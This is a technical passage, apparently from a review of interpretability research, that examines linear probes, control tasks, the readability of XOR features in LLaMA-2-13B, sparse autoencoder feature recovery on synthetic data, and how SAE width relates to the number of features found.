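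A probe can also fail because of its design. In *Before the Choice* (2026), a model was competent at choosing between two actions, but a probe for an intermediate step scored 0.020, while a baseline using only seven features of the text and the model's choice scored 0.195. A later check found that the probe was insensitive to the identities of the labels, so its failure was not evidence that the model lacked the information. An improved probe could read the continuation that the model chose but found no additional signal for the one it rejected. This is better evidence that the signal was absent, because the same probe had worked on a similar target, though it holds only for that type of probe.

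### Control tasks

Researchers worried early on that a probe might learn a task by itself. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed training the same kind of probe on a control task with random answers. For part-of-speech tagging, they gave each distinct word a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Linear probes tagged parts of speech about as accurately as probes with hidden layers and were more selective.

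The method assumes that the activations contain no information that helps with the control task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questioned this after its probe reached 74.48% accuracy on random tags, only 19.80 percentage points below its accuracy on real ones. An activation that identifies the word is enough to look up the word's random tag. If each word had a fixed activation, and the vocabulary had at most d + 1 words with activations in general position, even a linear probe could solve the control task perfectly.

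*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) replaced accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. A probe that needs many examples or a complicated rule requires more bits, even if it is equally accurate. This measure avoids some of the tuning that selectivity requires.

Recent control tasks target particular shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether transplanting an activation from a chain of reasoning would make a model answer correctly. Activations from earlier positions in the chain worked more often, so a probe could do well by recognising the position alone. The control shuffled the labels among activations from the same position. All 50 probes in the main comparison beat their controls,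 by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another, on a scale where chance is 0.5 and perfect ranking is 1. *Refit the Probe* shuffled whole sequences of labels between inputs. On a task of tracking whether a count is odd or even, the control probes scored within 0.2 percentage points of 50%, while the real probes exceeded 99.9%.

These tests rule out memorising and simple shortcuts, but they do not separate stored features from computable ones. The rule a + b > 1.5 gets every AND right and does no better than chance on shuffled labels, so it has the highest possible selectivity, and its description is short. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) takes high selectivity as a sign that the activations genuinely encode the property. They do in the sense that they determine its value, but the property need not have its own direction.

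### XORs of arbitrary features

XOR is a stricter test than AND, because a linear probe cannot read it from the directions for a and b alone. The researcher Rohin Shah had suggested that language models represent the XORs of their features, even when the XORs have no obvious use. Sam Marks (2024) set out to disprove this in the forum post *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, but the experiments supported it.

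Marks used true and false statements about the locations of cities, together with their negations, and put "Alice:" before half of them and "Bob:" before the rest. Linear probes read layer 14 of LLaMA-2-13B at the full stop that ended each statement. They classified the XOR of "starts with Alice" and "is negated" (whether exactly one of them was true) almost without error. Marks then subtracted the average activation of the negated statements from the activation of each negated statement, and did the same for the statements that weren't negated. A linear probe could no longer read the negation, but it could still read the XOR.

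A small departure from simple addition can let a linear probe read any Boolean function of two features, a and b. If each activation is the sum of a direction for a and a direction for b, the average activations for the four combinations of a and b are the corners of a parallelogram, which lies in a plane. If one average is slightly off that plane, a linear classifier can give the four averages any labels. LLaMA-2-13B has 5,120 dimensions, so the average could leave the plane in many directions, but the departure must be large compared with the noise in the same direction.

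These results call for caution because the data set was small. Marks trained the probes on about 2,400 statements, but each probe had 5,121 parameters, so it could have fitted any labels on the training set. Memorising does not explain the near-perfect scores, which were on held-out statements. But some probes scored below 50%. Marks attributed this to balancing each word across the whole data set, which meant that an accidental correlation in the training part was reversed in the test part. Marks later repeated the experiments with 10,000 texts as a check.

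The results had two troubling implications. First, if models also represented XORs of XORs, a model with N features would have about 2ᴺ of these combinations. Second, probes should transfer badly to new data. A probe trained to read a on inputs where b is never active would use both the direction for a and the direction for the XOR of a and b, because the two always agree on those inputs. On inputs where b is always active, the two are opposites, so the probe's accuracy would fall to 50% if both directions were equally strong.

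Probes often transfer better than that. Marks found that the XOR directions were weaker than those for the original features, which helps transfer a great deal. If the XOR direction is half as strong as a's and perpendicular to it, a probe that weights each direction by its strength still classifies a correctly when b is active, but with a margin 40% smaller than when b is inactive.

Marks and the readers of the post proposed several explanations:

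- XORs might be readable by chance in any large network. Marks rejected this after shuffling the weights within each of the model's parameter matrices and repeating the experiments.
- The model might compute many useful features that are slightly correlated with "a and b". A probe could add up these faint signals and obtain the XOR as a + b − 2(a AND b). Marks considered this the most likely explanation but found it surprising that the probes were so accurate.
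- Features might interfere while the model computes them. If a and b share neurons or attention heads, the contribution of a will be a little different when b is active.
- The model might compute many combinations early because later layers could need any of them. Shah thought that some XORs are useful and others accidental, and suggested that an XOR with "not" might capture the effect of negation.

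Hänni and colleagues later returned to the idea that ANDs could be readable by chance. They proved that every AND is readable after one random layer, provided the layer is wide and its inputs are clean and sparse. Marks's shuffled model seems to count against this idea, but its words had to pass through many random layers before they reached the full stop.

One reader could not fully replicate the result with another model and a data set of product reviews. Probes for the two original features exceeded 90% accuracy, but accuracy for the XOR varied by layer and reached at most 75%. With balanced labels, a linear rule could reach 75% even if the model stored only the two original features.

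Even a perfect XOR probe does not show that the model stores the XOR. Suppose the activation is

x = au + bv + (ab)w

where ab is the AND and u, v and w are three directions. Since the XOR equals a + b − 2ab, the same activation can be written as

x = a(u + w/2) + b(v + w/2) − XOR · (w/2)

The third direction can therefore represent either the AND or the XOR, and the activations do not determine which.

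An extension of Marks's subtraction can test whether there is a third direction. A researcher can subtract the best linear estimate of the activation from a and b, then train probes for their AND and XOR on the remainder. If the activation stores only a, b and features independent of them, the remainder contains no information about the AND or XOR, and both probes fail. If a probe still succeeds, the activation contains something beyond a sum of the two. The test requires knowing which features a probe might be combining, and for a property such as "is sarcastic" there may be no complete list.

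*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) starts with a trained probe and traces its score back to the learned features that contribute to it. In Llama-3.2-1B, probes for properties such as toxicity and truthfulness drew on features specific to the concept and on general ones, including features for place names and common function words. A probe's direction can therefore mix several features, some of which the model may not use for that property. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) found that removing SAE features that mattered to both the probe and the model's answer changed the answer much more often than removing features that only the probe used.

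## Recovery experiments on synthetic data with known features

Researchers can't check an SAE's latents against the features a language model stores, because nobody has a list of those features. So they also train SAEs on artificial activations built from features they chose.

### Building the data and scoring the result

The experimenter first draws m feature directions in d dimensions, usually at random and with m larger than d. To make each artificial activation, the experimenter randomly chooses which features are active and their values, then sums the corresponding directions multiplied by those values. The experimenter trains an SAE on many such activations without giving it access to the features, then compares its latents with the true features.

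The latents are in arbitrary order, so they first have to be paired with features. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity, and the average similarity of the pairs is the mean correlation coefficient, or MCC. Papers use this name for two different scores. Barin-Pacela and colleagues correlate the values of each latent with the values of its feature over many inputs, so their score depends on both the encoder and the dictionary. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses the cosine similarity between a latent's decoder column and its feature's direction, which measures only the dictionary. In Cui and colleagues' example of three directions at 120°, the SAE would get a perfect cosine score even though two of the three active features are missing from its codes.

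A third score, F1, measures whether the right latents are active. Precision is the share of detected features that are really active, recall is the share of active features that the SAE detects, and

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

In the earlier example of a million features in 4,096 dimensions, a cut-off of 0.5 gives an F1 of 0.22 because most detections are false, while a cut-off of 0.7 gives 0.97. Plain accuracy is above 99.9% in both cases because almost every feature is inactive. F1 also depends on how latents are paired with features. SynthSAEBench pairs each latent with the feature closest in direction, while *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes a version that pairs each latent with the feature best correlated with it.

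*Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, a 2022 interim report from the AI company Conjecture, described an early experiment of this kind. The synthetic data had 512 features, each a random direction in 256 dimensions, with five active on average. A plain SAE with an L1 penalty recovered nearly all of them, which slightly surprised the researchers. It worked with penalty weights from about 0.03 to 0.3 and with dictionaries from one to eight times as large as the true one. When the penalty was too weak, the SAE reconstructed the activations well but recovered the features poorly.

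With five active features in 256 dimensions, typical interference is only √(5/256), or about 0.14, which makes this an easy case. The score also didn't penalize latents that matched no feature, because it counted only the best-matching latent for each feature.

### The wrong number of active latents

A penalty outside the right range gives the SAE the wrong L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso studied this problem in *Sparse but Wrong* with perpendicular feature directions, so there was no interference. In their five-feature experiment, the SAE mixed positively correlated features when L0 was too low. When they made the correlations negative, four latents picked up a negative component of the fifth feature instead. This could affect many latents in a language model, because most specific topics rarely occur together. Their example is a latent for French poetry that includes a negative component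 of "Harry Potter".

A larger experiment had 50 correlated features in 100 dimensions, with 11 active on average. With L0 set to 11, the SAE learned every feature. With L0 set to 18, it mixed some features but still had many correct latents. With L0 set to 5, every latent was a mixture, and the latents for common features were the worst.

These mixtures gave a lower loss than the true features. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE built from the true directions. At an L0 of 1 or 2, the trained SAEs explained more than twice as much variance as the true dictionary. Researchers often compare SAE designs by plotting reconstruction against L0, and on such a plot the correct dictionary would look worse than the incorrect one.

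Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also tried to find the right L0 without knowing the features. On a typical input, most features are absent, so most columns of a correct dictionary should have almost no overlap with the activation. A column that mixes several features overlaps with more inputs. They therefore ranked the overlaps and recorded one far enough down the list to be past any plausible number of active features. In the 50-feature experiment, this overlap was lowest when L0 was 11.

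In SAEs with 32,768 latents trained on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, the same overlap rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Classifiers that used only a few latents also worked best near 200. Many published SAEs have an L0 below 100, so they may be too sparse. But these results don't establish that about 200 features are active, because Gemma's overlap kept falling slowly at higher values of L0, and directions in superposition overlap with the activation even when the dictionary is correct. There may also be no single right L0, since at 750 some of Gemma's latents seemed to become cleaner while others became more mixed.

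### New combinations of familiar features

Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested whether decoders still work when familiar features occur in new combinations. A small example based on theirs shows what can go wrong. Suppose three features have directions of length 1 in a plane, at 120° to each other, so that a₃ = −a₁ − a₂. Two features are active at a time, with values between 0 and 1. In training, feature 2 is always active, together with either feature 1 or feature 3. A linear probe can then tell perfectly whether f₁ is above ½, by expressing the activation in terms of a₁ and a₂ and reading off the coefficient of a₁. But when features 1 and 3 are active together,

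f₁a₁ + f₃a₃ = (f₁ − f₃)a₁ − f₃a₂

The probe now measures f₁ − f₃ instead of f₁. If both values are uniformly distributed, its accuracy falls from 100% to 62.5%. Per-sample inference avoids this error because only one pair of positive values can produce each activation.

The main experiments used between 50 and 10,000 features, with 10 active on each input and values spread evenly between 0 and 1. Feature 1 occurred only with features from the first half of the list in training, and only with features from the second half in the test. Barin-Pacela and colleagues measured MCC and trained a classifier on each method's codes to predict whether feature 1's value was above ½.

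They used FISTA for per-sample inference. This algorithm repeatedly adjusts all the latents to reduce the reconstruction error and then shrinks them towards zero. They applied it in two ways:

- The "oracle" runs FISTA with the true dictionary, so it shows how well the features can be recovered when nothing has to be learned.
- DL-FISTA also has to learn the dictionary. It alternates between finding codes with FISTA and adjusting the dictionary to fit them.

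The oracle's accuracy on new combinations was about 97% at every size. The paper reports the oracle's MCC as at least 0.95 in the results section but at least 0.83 in the conclusion, possibly because the first figure is for familiar combinations and the second is for new ones. The paper calls the oracle's recovery "near-perfect", which is too strong for the lower figure, because a correlation of 0.83 accounts for only about 69% of a feature's variance.

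The task was hard even with the true dictionary. With 100 features, the activations had 47 dimensions, which is 2k log(m/k) rounded up. In a separate experiment that varied the number of dimensions, the oracle's recovery became reliable at about this point. SAEs also improved with more dimensions, but their MCC levelled off between 0.2 and 0.5.

With up to 500 features, DL-FISTA classified new combinations at 92% accuracy, compared with 83% for a linear probe on the activations. SAE codes had no consistent advantage over the activations. DL-FISTA got worse with more features, and its MCC was only about 0.3 at 10,000 features.

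### Too few examples of each feature

Barin-Pacela and colleagues take DL-FISTA's decline as evidence that dictionary learning becomes difficult at scale. But the experiments that varied the number of features used 5,000 training activations. Each activation had 10 active features, so the training data contained 50,000 feature occurrences, an average of 100 per feature with 500 features but only 5 with 10,000.

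The paper's experiment with different amounts of data suggests that its tests at 10,000 features used too few activations. With 100 features, DL-FISTA had an MCC of about 0.5 after 100 activations, or about 10 occurrences per feature, and 0.98 after 1,000 activations, or about 100 occurrences per feature. If larger dictionaries also need about 100 occurrences per feature, then 5,000 activations are enough for 500 features, the largest number at which DL-FISTA clearly succeeded. The experiments therefore do not show whether it would fail at 10,000 features with enough data.

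At 5,000 features, the directions either method learned had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.2 to 0.35 with the true ones. The number of activation dimensions at this size is unclear. If it again followed 2k log(m/k), it was about 125, and randomly chosen directions would have scored about 0.3.

More data did not improve feature recovery, at least with 100 features. The MCC of the ReLU and TopK SAEs stayed at about 0.35 to 0.45 with up to 100,000 activations, even though that many activations contain about 10,000 occurrences of each feature. The MCC of the JumpReLU SAEs fell from about 0.45 to below 0.1.

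### Replacing the encoder

Barin-Pacela and colleagues concluded that the SAE's dictionary, rather than its encoder, is the bottleneck. They kept each trained SAE's dictionary and replaced its encoder with FISTA, which should have improved the codes greatly if the dictionary were good. But the MCC stayed between about 0.15 and 0.4 in most cases, while DL-FISTA, which learned its own dictionary, reached 0.75 to 0.95 at the smaller sizes. Starting FISTA from the SAE's codes made no difference after 100 steps. Rescaling the dictionary's columns did not help either, because their lengths were already right and their directions were wrong.

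The TopK SAE with 100 features is an important exception, because its encoder was clearly the main problem. Its dictionary was good, with an average cosine similarity of 0.93 between the decoder columns and the true directions. Yet only about half of the latents it activated were correct, and the encoder's codes had an MCC of 0.35 to 0.45 on familiar combinations. With FISTA in place of the encoder, the same dictionary reached 0.87 on new combinations.

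The paper gives conflicting accounts of TopK at larger sizes. According to the text, TopK has an advantage only at small sizes, and just 3% of the latents it activated at 5,000 features were correct. But a figure caption reports that its cosine similarity is above 0.9 at every size. The appendix also describes the encoder swap as a consistent improvement, especially on new combinations, while the main text reports no meaningful gain. FISTA's sparsity penalty may explain part of this difference. At 5,000 features, FISTA with the best penalty tested reached an MCC of about 0.4 on the ReLU and JumpReLU dictionaries, which was higher than the 0.25 or so reached by the SAEs' own encoders but still far below the oracle.

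The ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs had bad dictionaries, but they also had the wrong L0. With 100 features, they activated about 90% of their latents on each input, although only 10 features were active. With 5,000 features, the ReLU SAE activated about 120 latents and the JumpReLU SAE about 300. *Sparse but Wrong* found that an L0 far above the true value leads to mixed features even when all directions are perpendicular. A stronger sparsity penalty might therefore have produced better dictionaries. The TopK SAE, whose L0 was correct by design, learned a good dictionary at the size where data were plentiful.

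Replacing the encoder after training is also a limited test. During training, the SAE adjusts its dictionary to whatever codes the encoder produces, so a weak encoder may have caused the errors in the dictionary. FISTA cannot correct them if the dictionary stays fixed. When Barin-Pacela and colleagues used DL-FISTA to continue training the TopK dictionary for 100 features, the dictionary's MCC rose from 0.87 to 0.94 within five rounds. DL-FISTA needed about 50 rounds to reach that score from a random dictionary.

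A more powerful one-pass encoder may still fail on new combinations of features. In a test with three features in two dimensions, Barin-Pacela and colleagues added a layer of 256 units to the encoder. The encoder recovered the combinations in its training data almost perfectly but mapped every new combination onto one of them.

### Encoders that correct themselves

Vompa suggests a different reason for the SAEs' failure on new combinations: their encoders make a single linear measurement of each feature, and so are subject to the limits on linear readout. The proposed IHT-SAE starts with the output of a TopK encoder and then repeats the correction

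z ← TopK(z + ηDᵀ(x − Dz))

Here x − Dz is the part of the activation that the current latents do not explain. The encoder projects this remainder onto every dictionary direction, adds η times the results to the latents, and again keeps only the largest latents. The step sizes η are learned during training.

For example, suppose two features with values 1 and 0.8 have directions that overlap by 0.5. Reading along each direction gives 1.4 and 1.3, because each feature adds to the other's reading. With η = 1, the first correction gives 0.75 and 0.60, the second 1.10 and 0.93, and the third 0.94 and 0.75. The estimates alternate between too low and too high as they approach the correct values.

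Matching pursuit, an older method that other researchers have built into SAEs, picks one latent at a time. It finds the latent whose direction best fits the activation, subtracts that latent's contribution and repeats the process on the remainder. In the example, it gives the first feature a value of 1.4 and the second 0.6, and it does not correct the first value afterward. It works best with one step per active feature, so the researcher has to know how many features are active.

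Vompa compared the iterative IHT-SAE with a single-pass TopK encoder on synthetic data with 1,024 features in 128 dimensions and up to 49 features active at once. Each SAE trained on about 10 million activations, 2,000 times as many as in Barin-Pacela and colleagues' comparison of different sizes. IHT-SAE identified the active features better, which supports the idea that a single pass can limit recovery when many features are active. With 20 active features, typical interference in 128 dimensions is √(20/128), or about 0.40.

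Vompa trained each encoder together with its own dictionary, however, so part of the improvement may come from better dictionaries. The encoder swap tests Vompa's explanation more directly. If one-pass decoding were the whole problem, switching to FISTA should have fixed the results for every dictionary, but it clearly did so only for TopK's dictionary at 100 features.

Even in that case, the limits on linear readout explain only part of the failure. For 100 independent features in 47 dimensions, the best linear estimates explain about 47% of the variance, which corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.69. The TopK encoder's MCC was at most about 0.45, well below what the best linear readout could have achieved.

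### Thousands of correlated features

Both sets of experiments used nearly independent features. SynthSAEBench is a more realistic test, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and 34 active on average. Some features are much more common than others, and many are correlated. Most features also belong to hierarchies, in which a feature such as "dog" can be active only when "animal" is, and never together with "bird". Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that the closest feature directions overlap about as much as they would if a model the size of Gemma-2-2B stored a billion features.

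The SAEs had 4,096 latents and were trained on 200 million activations. They were deliberately given fewer latents than the data had features, because this is probably also true of SAEs for language models. The best design was the Matryoshka SAE, which also has to reconstruct each activation using only the first part of its list of latents, and so tends to put common, general features first. Its F1 peaked at about 0.88. Linear probes trained with labels for the 4,096 most common features reached an average F1 of 0.974.

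This comparison is further evidence that one-pass decoding is not the only cause of the SAEs' shortfall. Like the SAE encoders, the probes read each feature with a single weighted sum and a threshold, so an encoder with the right weights could have done better than any of the SAEs. Interference was about √(34/768), or 0.21, compared with 0.46 in the 47-dimensional experiment. With milder interference, the limits on linear readout matter less, and learning the right weights without labels becomes the harder part.

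A stronger encoder made feature recovery worse. The matching pursuit SAE reconstructed the activations best but had poor MCC and F1 scores. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put the features into fewer dimensions, this SAE's explained variance rose while its recovery of features fell. They think it exploits accidental overlaps between directions. With only one latent for every four features, part of the activations is always left to explain, and a flexible encoder can use unrelated latents to explain it. Their comparison did not include IHT-SAE, which may or may not have the same weakness.

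The scores can also move in opposite directions. When the values of active features varied more, every SAE's dictionary improved, but F1 fell because weak features were hard to distinguish from interference. Stronger correlations between features improved reconstruction and slightly lowered F1, as *Sparse but Wrong* would predict.

### The same methods on real models

On real activations, researchers can only measure recovery indirectly. Barin-Pacela and colleagues trained classifiers on the codes from each method for eight tasks, such as recognising the topic of a news story or the sentiment of a product review. On Pythia-70M, classifiers averaged 92.21% accuracy with either the SAE's codes or the raw activations, and 92.38% with DL-FISTA's codes. The difference is about 14 of 8,000 test texts. All the Pythia dictionaries were trained on only 50,000 tokens.

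On Gemma-2-2B, with 16,384 latents, DL-FISTA averaged 95.79% across eight tasks, the raw activations 95.62% and a TopK SAE 94.63%. DL-FISTA beat the SAE on all eight tasks and the raw activations on six. This shows that per-sample inference is practical with a dictionary of this size, but DL-FISTA changes both the dictionary and the encoder, so it is unclear which made the difference. The tests also did not deliberately include new combinations of features, and Barin-Pacela and colleagues know of no public language benchmark that does.

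Vompa compared encoders on Qwen3-4B, a language model, and on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. All the SAEs used 32 active latents. The table gives each SAE's explained variance and how much the model's prediction loss rose when the SAE's reconstruction replaced the original activation.

| Encoder | CLIP, explained variance | CLIP, added loss | Qwen3-4B, explained variance | Qwen3-4B, added loss |
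|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.700 | 0.056 | 0.999 | 0.100 |
| IHT-SAE, 4 corrections | 0.751 | 0.029 | 0.999 | 0.098 |
| IHT-SAE, 8 corrections | 0.758 | 0.023 | 0.999 | 0.125 |
| IHT-SAE, 16 corrections | 0.758 | 0.026 | 0.999 | 0.132 |
| Matching pursuit, 32 steps | 0.762 | 0.020 | 0.999 | 0.041 |

All the iterative encoders did better than TopK on CLIP. On Qwen3-4B, IHT-SAE did worse than TopK with 8 or 16 corrections, while matching pursuit cut the added loss by more than half. Vompa attributes this to a few very large components in the language model's activations, which matching pursuit can remove first. These components probably also account for nearly all of the variance, which would explain why every encoder has the same explained variance.

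These numbers don't measure whether the latents match features. In SynthSAEBench, matching pursuit had the best reconstructions but poor latents, so its low loss on Qwen3-4B is not evidence that it found more of the model's features.

### What the synthetic data leave out

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that SAEs should do best on synthetic data, where every feature has a direction, so a design that fails there is unlikely to work on a language model. This is reasonable if the synthetic data are otherwise no harder than a real model's activations, but nobody knows how many features a real model has, how often they occur or how they are correlated. With 100 active features in 4,096 dimensions, typical interference would be 0.16, about a third of its level in the 47-dimensional experiment, so an encoder that fails in that experiment could still work on a language model.

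SynthSAEBench includes simplified correlations and hierarchies, but all its features are one-dimensional. Some concepts in language models seem to have more than one dimension. The days of the week, for instance, can lie around a circle, and an SAE might cover it with several latents that each respond to a part of it. Vompa argues that a linear readout can still pick out a single day, like Monday, as a point on the circle. Even so, it would be unclear whether to count the circle as one feature, two (one per dimension) or seven (one per day), and we would have to choose before scoring an SAE by matching its latents to single directions.

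Researchers using synthetic data also choose which features are stored. If only "red" and "triangle" have directions, a latent for "red triangle" is an error, whereas the same latent might be correct in a language model.

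## Feature counts and dictionary width in language models

Researchers have no list of a language model's true features. They choose the dictionary width n, so an SAE with a million latents is not evidence that the model has a million features. They can learn more by widening the dictionary and checking how the reconstruction error falls and whether the same latents keep appearing.

### Wider dictionaries and the remaining error

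In 2024 two AI companies scaled SAEs to millions of latents. At OpenAI, Gao and colleagues trained their largest SAE on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4 activations. At Anthropic, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet (*Scaling Monosemanticity*). In all three, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the SAE explained at least 65% of the variance.

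Many of the added latents were dead, which Templeton and colleagues defined as not activating on a sample of 10 million tokens. The dead share rose from 2% in the smallest SAE to 35% and then 65% in the largest, so 32 times as many latents gave only about 11 times as many live ones. A latent for something that occurs once in 10 million tokens would have a 37% chance of not activating on that sample, so a few of the dead latents may just activate very rarely.

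Gao and colleagues also fitted a scaling law at one layer of GPT-4. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, restate it. For a fixed L0,

error = A/nˢ + B

where B is the error that would remain at any width. With 50 active latents, s was 0.181. Doubling the width then removes only 12% of the part that can shrink, and halving that part takes 46 times as many latents. According to the survey *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (2025), Gao and colleagues also found that larger language models need more latents for the same error.

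Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, trained SAEs with 32 active latents on a middle layer of Llama-3.1 8B. Explained variance rose from 0.653 with 16,000 latents to 0.720 with 128,000, and each doubling added less than the one before. Their fitted curve levels off at 0.760 as width grows, but this ceiling does not apply to every SAE. A JumpReLU SAE with about 100 active latents reached 0.763 with only 32,000 latents. Part of the 24% of variance left unexplained at the ceiling is therefore due to the limit on how many latents can be active at once, and is not evidence of missing features.

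Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, mention two other possible sources of error. Activations may contain an extraordinary number of very rare features, or they may not have the structure that SAEs assume. A wider dictionary should slowly recover more of the rare features, but it would not fix errors caused by a wrong assumption about structure.

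*Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Riggs and Tegmark, 2024) splits an SAE's error into a part that a linear function of the activation can predict and a nonlinear remainder. As Zaher and colleagues recount, the nonlinear part stayed roughly constant in the middle layers of Gemma 2 while the SAE's width grew tenfold. If that part consisted of features that the SAE was too narrow to represent, the GPT-4 exponent would suggest a drop of about a third. Missing features might still explain the constant error if they are so rare that an SAE ten times wider learns few of them.

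Zaher and colleagues propose that curvature is responsible. A sum of a few fixed directions is flat, so it cannot follow a curved surface exactly. They trained SAEs on 150 artificial surfaces whose curvature and number of dimensions varied independently. The SAEs reconstructed the flat surfaces almost perfectly. On the rest, the number of dimensions mainly determined how fast the error fell as the dictionary widened, while curvature better predicted the error at the largest width. They have less evidence from real models. They fitted the law to 844 published SAEs for Gemma 2, but only six layers had enough different widths to estimate B. Within each of the two models, more curved layers had higher values of B. Training budgets also differed between widths, which could affect the fits.

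### How an SAE divides its latents among features

Michaud and colleagues treat SAE training as a problem of allocation. They assume that each latent serves a single feature and that different features occupy perpendicular subspaces. The total loss is then

p₁L₁(n₁) + p₂L₂(n₂) + …

where pᵢ is the chance that feature i is active, nᵢ is the number of latents it gets, and Lᵢ(nᵢ) is the average loss on that feature when it is active. The nᵢ add up to n. The assumptions are false in detail, since features in superposition overlap and some latents respond to combinations, but they make the problem solvable.

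The simplest features are either on, with value 1, or off. When such a feature is on, it adds 1 to the loss if it has no latent. With one latent, the SAE reconstructs the feature perfectly and it adds only the sparsity penalty λ. More latents for the same feature don't reduce the loss further. Giving feature i a latent therefore lowers the expected loss by pᵢ(1 − λ), where pᵢ is the probability that the feature is on. The loss is lowest when each of the n most frequent features gets one of the n latents, so the SAE finds n features.

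Suppose that the frequencies follow a power law, with features ranked from the most common to the rarest:

pᵢ ∝ 1/i^(1+α)

The features that still lack a latent then have a total frequency proportional to 1/n^α, so the loss falls as a power of n towards the constant penalty term. In this model with α = 0.5, a concept that is ten times rarer than another needs an SAE 4.6 times as wide to get a latent. This factor approaches ten as α approaches 0.

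According to Michaud and colleagues, this agrees with Templeton and colleagues' observation that SAEs in Claude 3 Sonnet acquired latents for concepts roughly in order of how often the concepts occur. It also fits the data requirements that Koriagin and colleagues measured. Their 16,000-latent SAE needed about 20 million distinct activations to come close to its best reconstruction, and their 128,000-latent SAE needed about 160 million. The wider SAE would be expected to need more data if its added latents represented rarer concepts, but it also has more weights to train.

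A feature can also have more than one dimension. Michaud and colleagues call such a feature a feature manifold if its values fill a curve or surface, like the circle on which the days of the week can lie. As in the earlier examples in a plane, four latents can reconstruct every point of a circle exactly, but the L1 penalty is lower when a latent points straight at the activation, so adding latents keeps lowering the loss. If the latents are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1 and reconstruct it exactly, their values add up to 1.27 on average with 4 latents, 1.05 with 8 and 1.006 with 24. When Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on a circle, the latents did spread out along it, a pattern they call tiling.

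Tiling gains little on a circle after a couple of dozen latents. On a surface with more dimensions, the same number of latents are much further apart, and the gains last longer. Michaud and colleagues describe this with a loss of

Lᵢ(nᵢ) = 1/nᵢ^β

where a small β means that the loss falls slowly and the feature can absorb many latents.

### A million latents

Take a case that Michaud and colleagues simulated. The most common feature is a manifold, all the others are on or off, and α is 0.5. To keep the sums simple, ignore the sparsity cost of the on-off features and measure frequencies relative to the most common one. If the SAE gives the manifold n₁ latents, one more saves about β/n₁^(1+β). If the rarest feature with a latent has rank r, that latent saves 1/r^(1+α). At the best allocation these two savings are equal, because otherwise moving a latent from one use to the other would lower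 the loss. Therefore

r^(1+α) = n₁^(1+β)/β

and n₁ + r is about n.

For β = 0.1 and a million latents, the solution is n₁ ≈ 893,000 and r ≈ 107,000. The SAE spends 89% of its latents on a single feature and finds about 107,000 features in all. The share gets worse with width:

| Latents | Features found | Share of latents |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3,050 | 30% |
| 1 million | 107,000 | 11% |
| 100 million | 3.3 million | 3.3% |

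The last row agrees with the simulation by Michaud and colleagues, which found about 3 million features with 100 million latents.

Whenever β is smaller than α, the manifold ends up with nearly all the latents, and the number of features found grows only like

n^((1+β)/(1+α))

which is n^0.73 here. If β is larger than α, the manifold's share shrinks instead. With β = 1, it would take about 31,000 of the million latents and leave 969,000 for other features.

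The same threshold applies if every feature is a manifold with the same β. Setting the savings equal for all features gives

nᵢ ∝ 1/i^γ, with γ = (1+α)/(1+β)

When β is smaller than α, γ is above 1 and the sum of 1/i^γ converges, so the most common features keep fixed shares of the latents however wide the SAE becomes. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the top feature takes about 300,000 of a million latents. If a feature counts as found once it gets at least one latent, the SAE finds only about 11,000 features. When β is larger than α, the number found approaches a constant fraction of n, equal to (β − α)/(1 + β). This fraction is a quarter for α = 0.5 and β = 1.

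### Whether real SAEs waste latents in this way

Michaud and colleagues leave this open because nobody knows α or β for a language model. We cannot tell from the measured scaling exponents, because in their model the loss falls like 1/n^α when α is smaller and like 1/n^β when β is smaller. The exponent of 0.181 for GPT-4 could be either α or β.

To estimate α, Michaud and colleagues ranked the latents of two Gemma 2 SAEs by how often they fire. On logarithmic axes, the slopes were −0.74 and −0.57, from which they infer an α of about 0.5 to 0.7. But their formula gives a slope of −(1 + α), so these slopes correspond to α values of −0.26 and −0.43. With a negative α, no positive β could put the SAE in the wasteful regime.

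Tiling would itself produce a shallow slope, so that result would be reassuring only if latents matched features one to one. In the example above, the 893,000 latents on the manifold would all fire about equally often, so their curve would be nearly flat. The slopes are therefore compatible with both answers. Michaud and colleagues also suggest, more speculatively, that α might equal the exponent with which a language model's own loss falls as the model grows. Other researchers have measured that exponent at 0.07 and 0.34.

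To estimate β, they trained SAEs on artificial manifolds. On hollow spheres of 6 to 8 dimensions, the loss was still falling at 10,000 latents, with a β of about 0.05. This is probably too low for predicting how latents are allocated, because the measured slope includes a constant loss from the sparsity penalty, whereas the allocation depends only on the loss that more latents can remove. With their λ of 0.1, the best possible loss without offsets on a sphere of radius 1 is λ − λ²/4, or 0.0975. The removable part should shrink roughly with the square of the distance between neighbouring latents, as it does on the circle. For a surface with D dimensions, this gives a β of about 2/D, which is below 0.5 only when D is more than 4. Even hollow manifolds would therefore be a problem mainly if they had many dimensions.

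When the points also varied in length, between 0.5 and 2, the loss instead stopped improving after about two latents per dimension, one for each sign. Michaud and colleagues consider this case more realistic because features in real models vary in intensity, and they call it probably the strongest argument that manifolds do not cause the problem.

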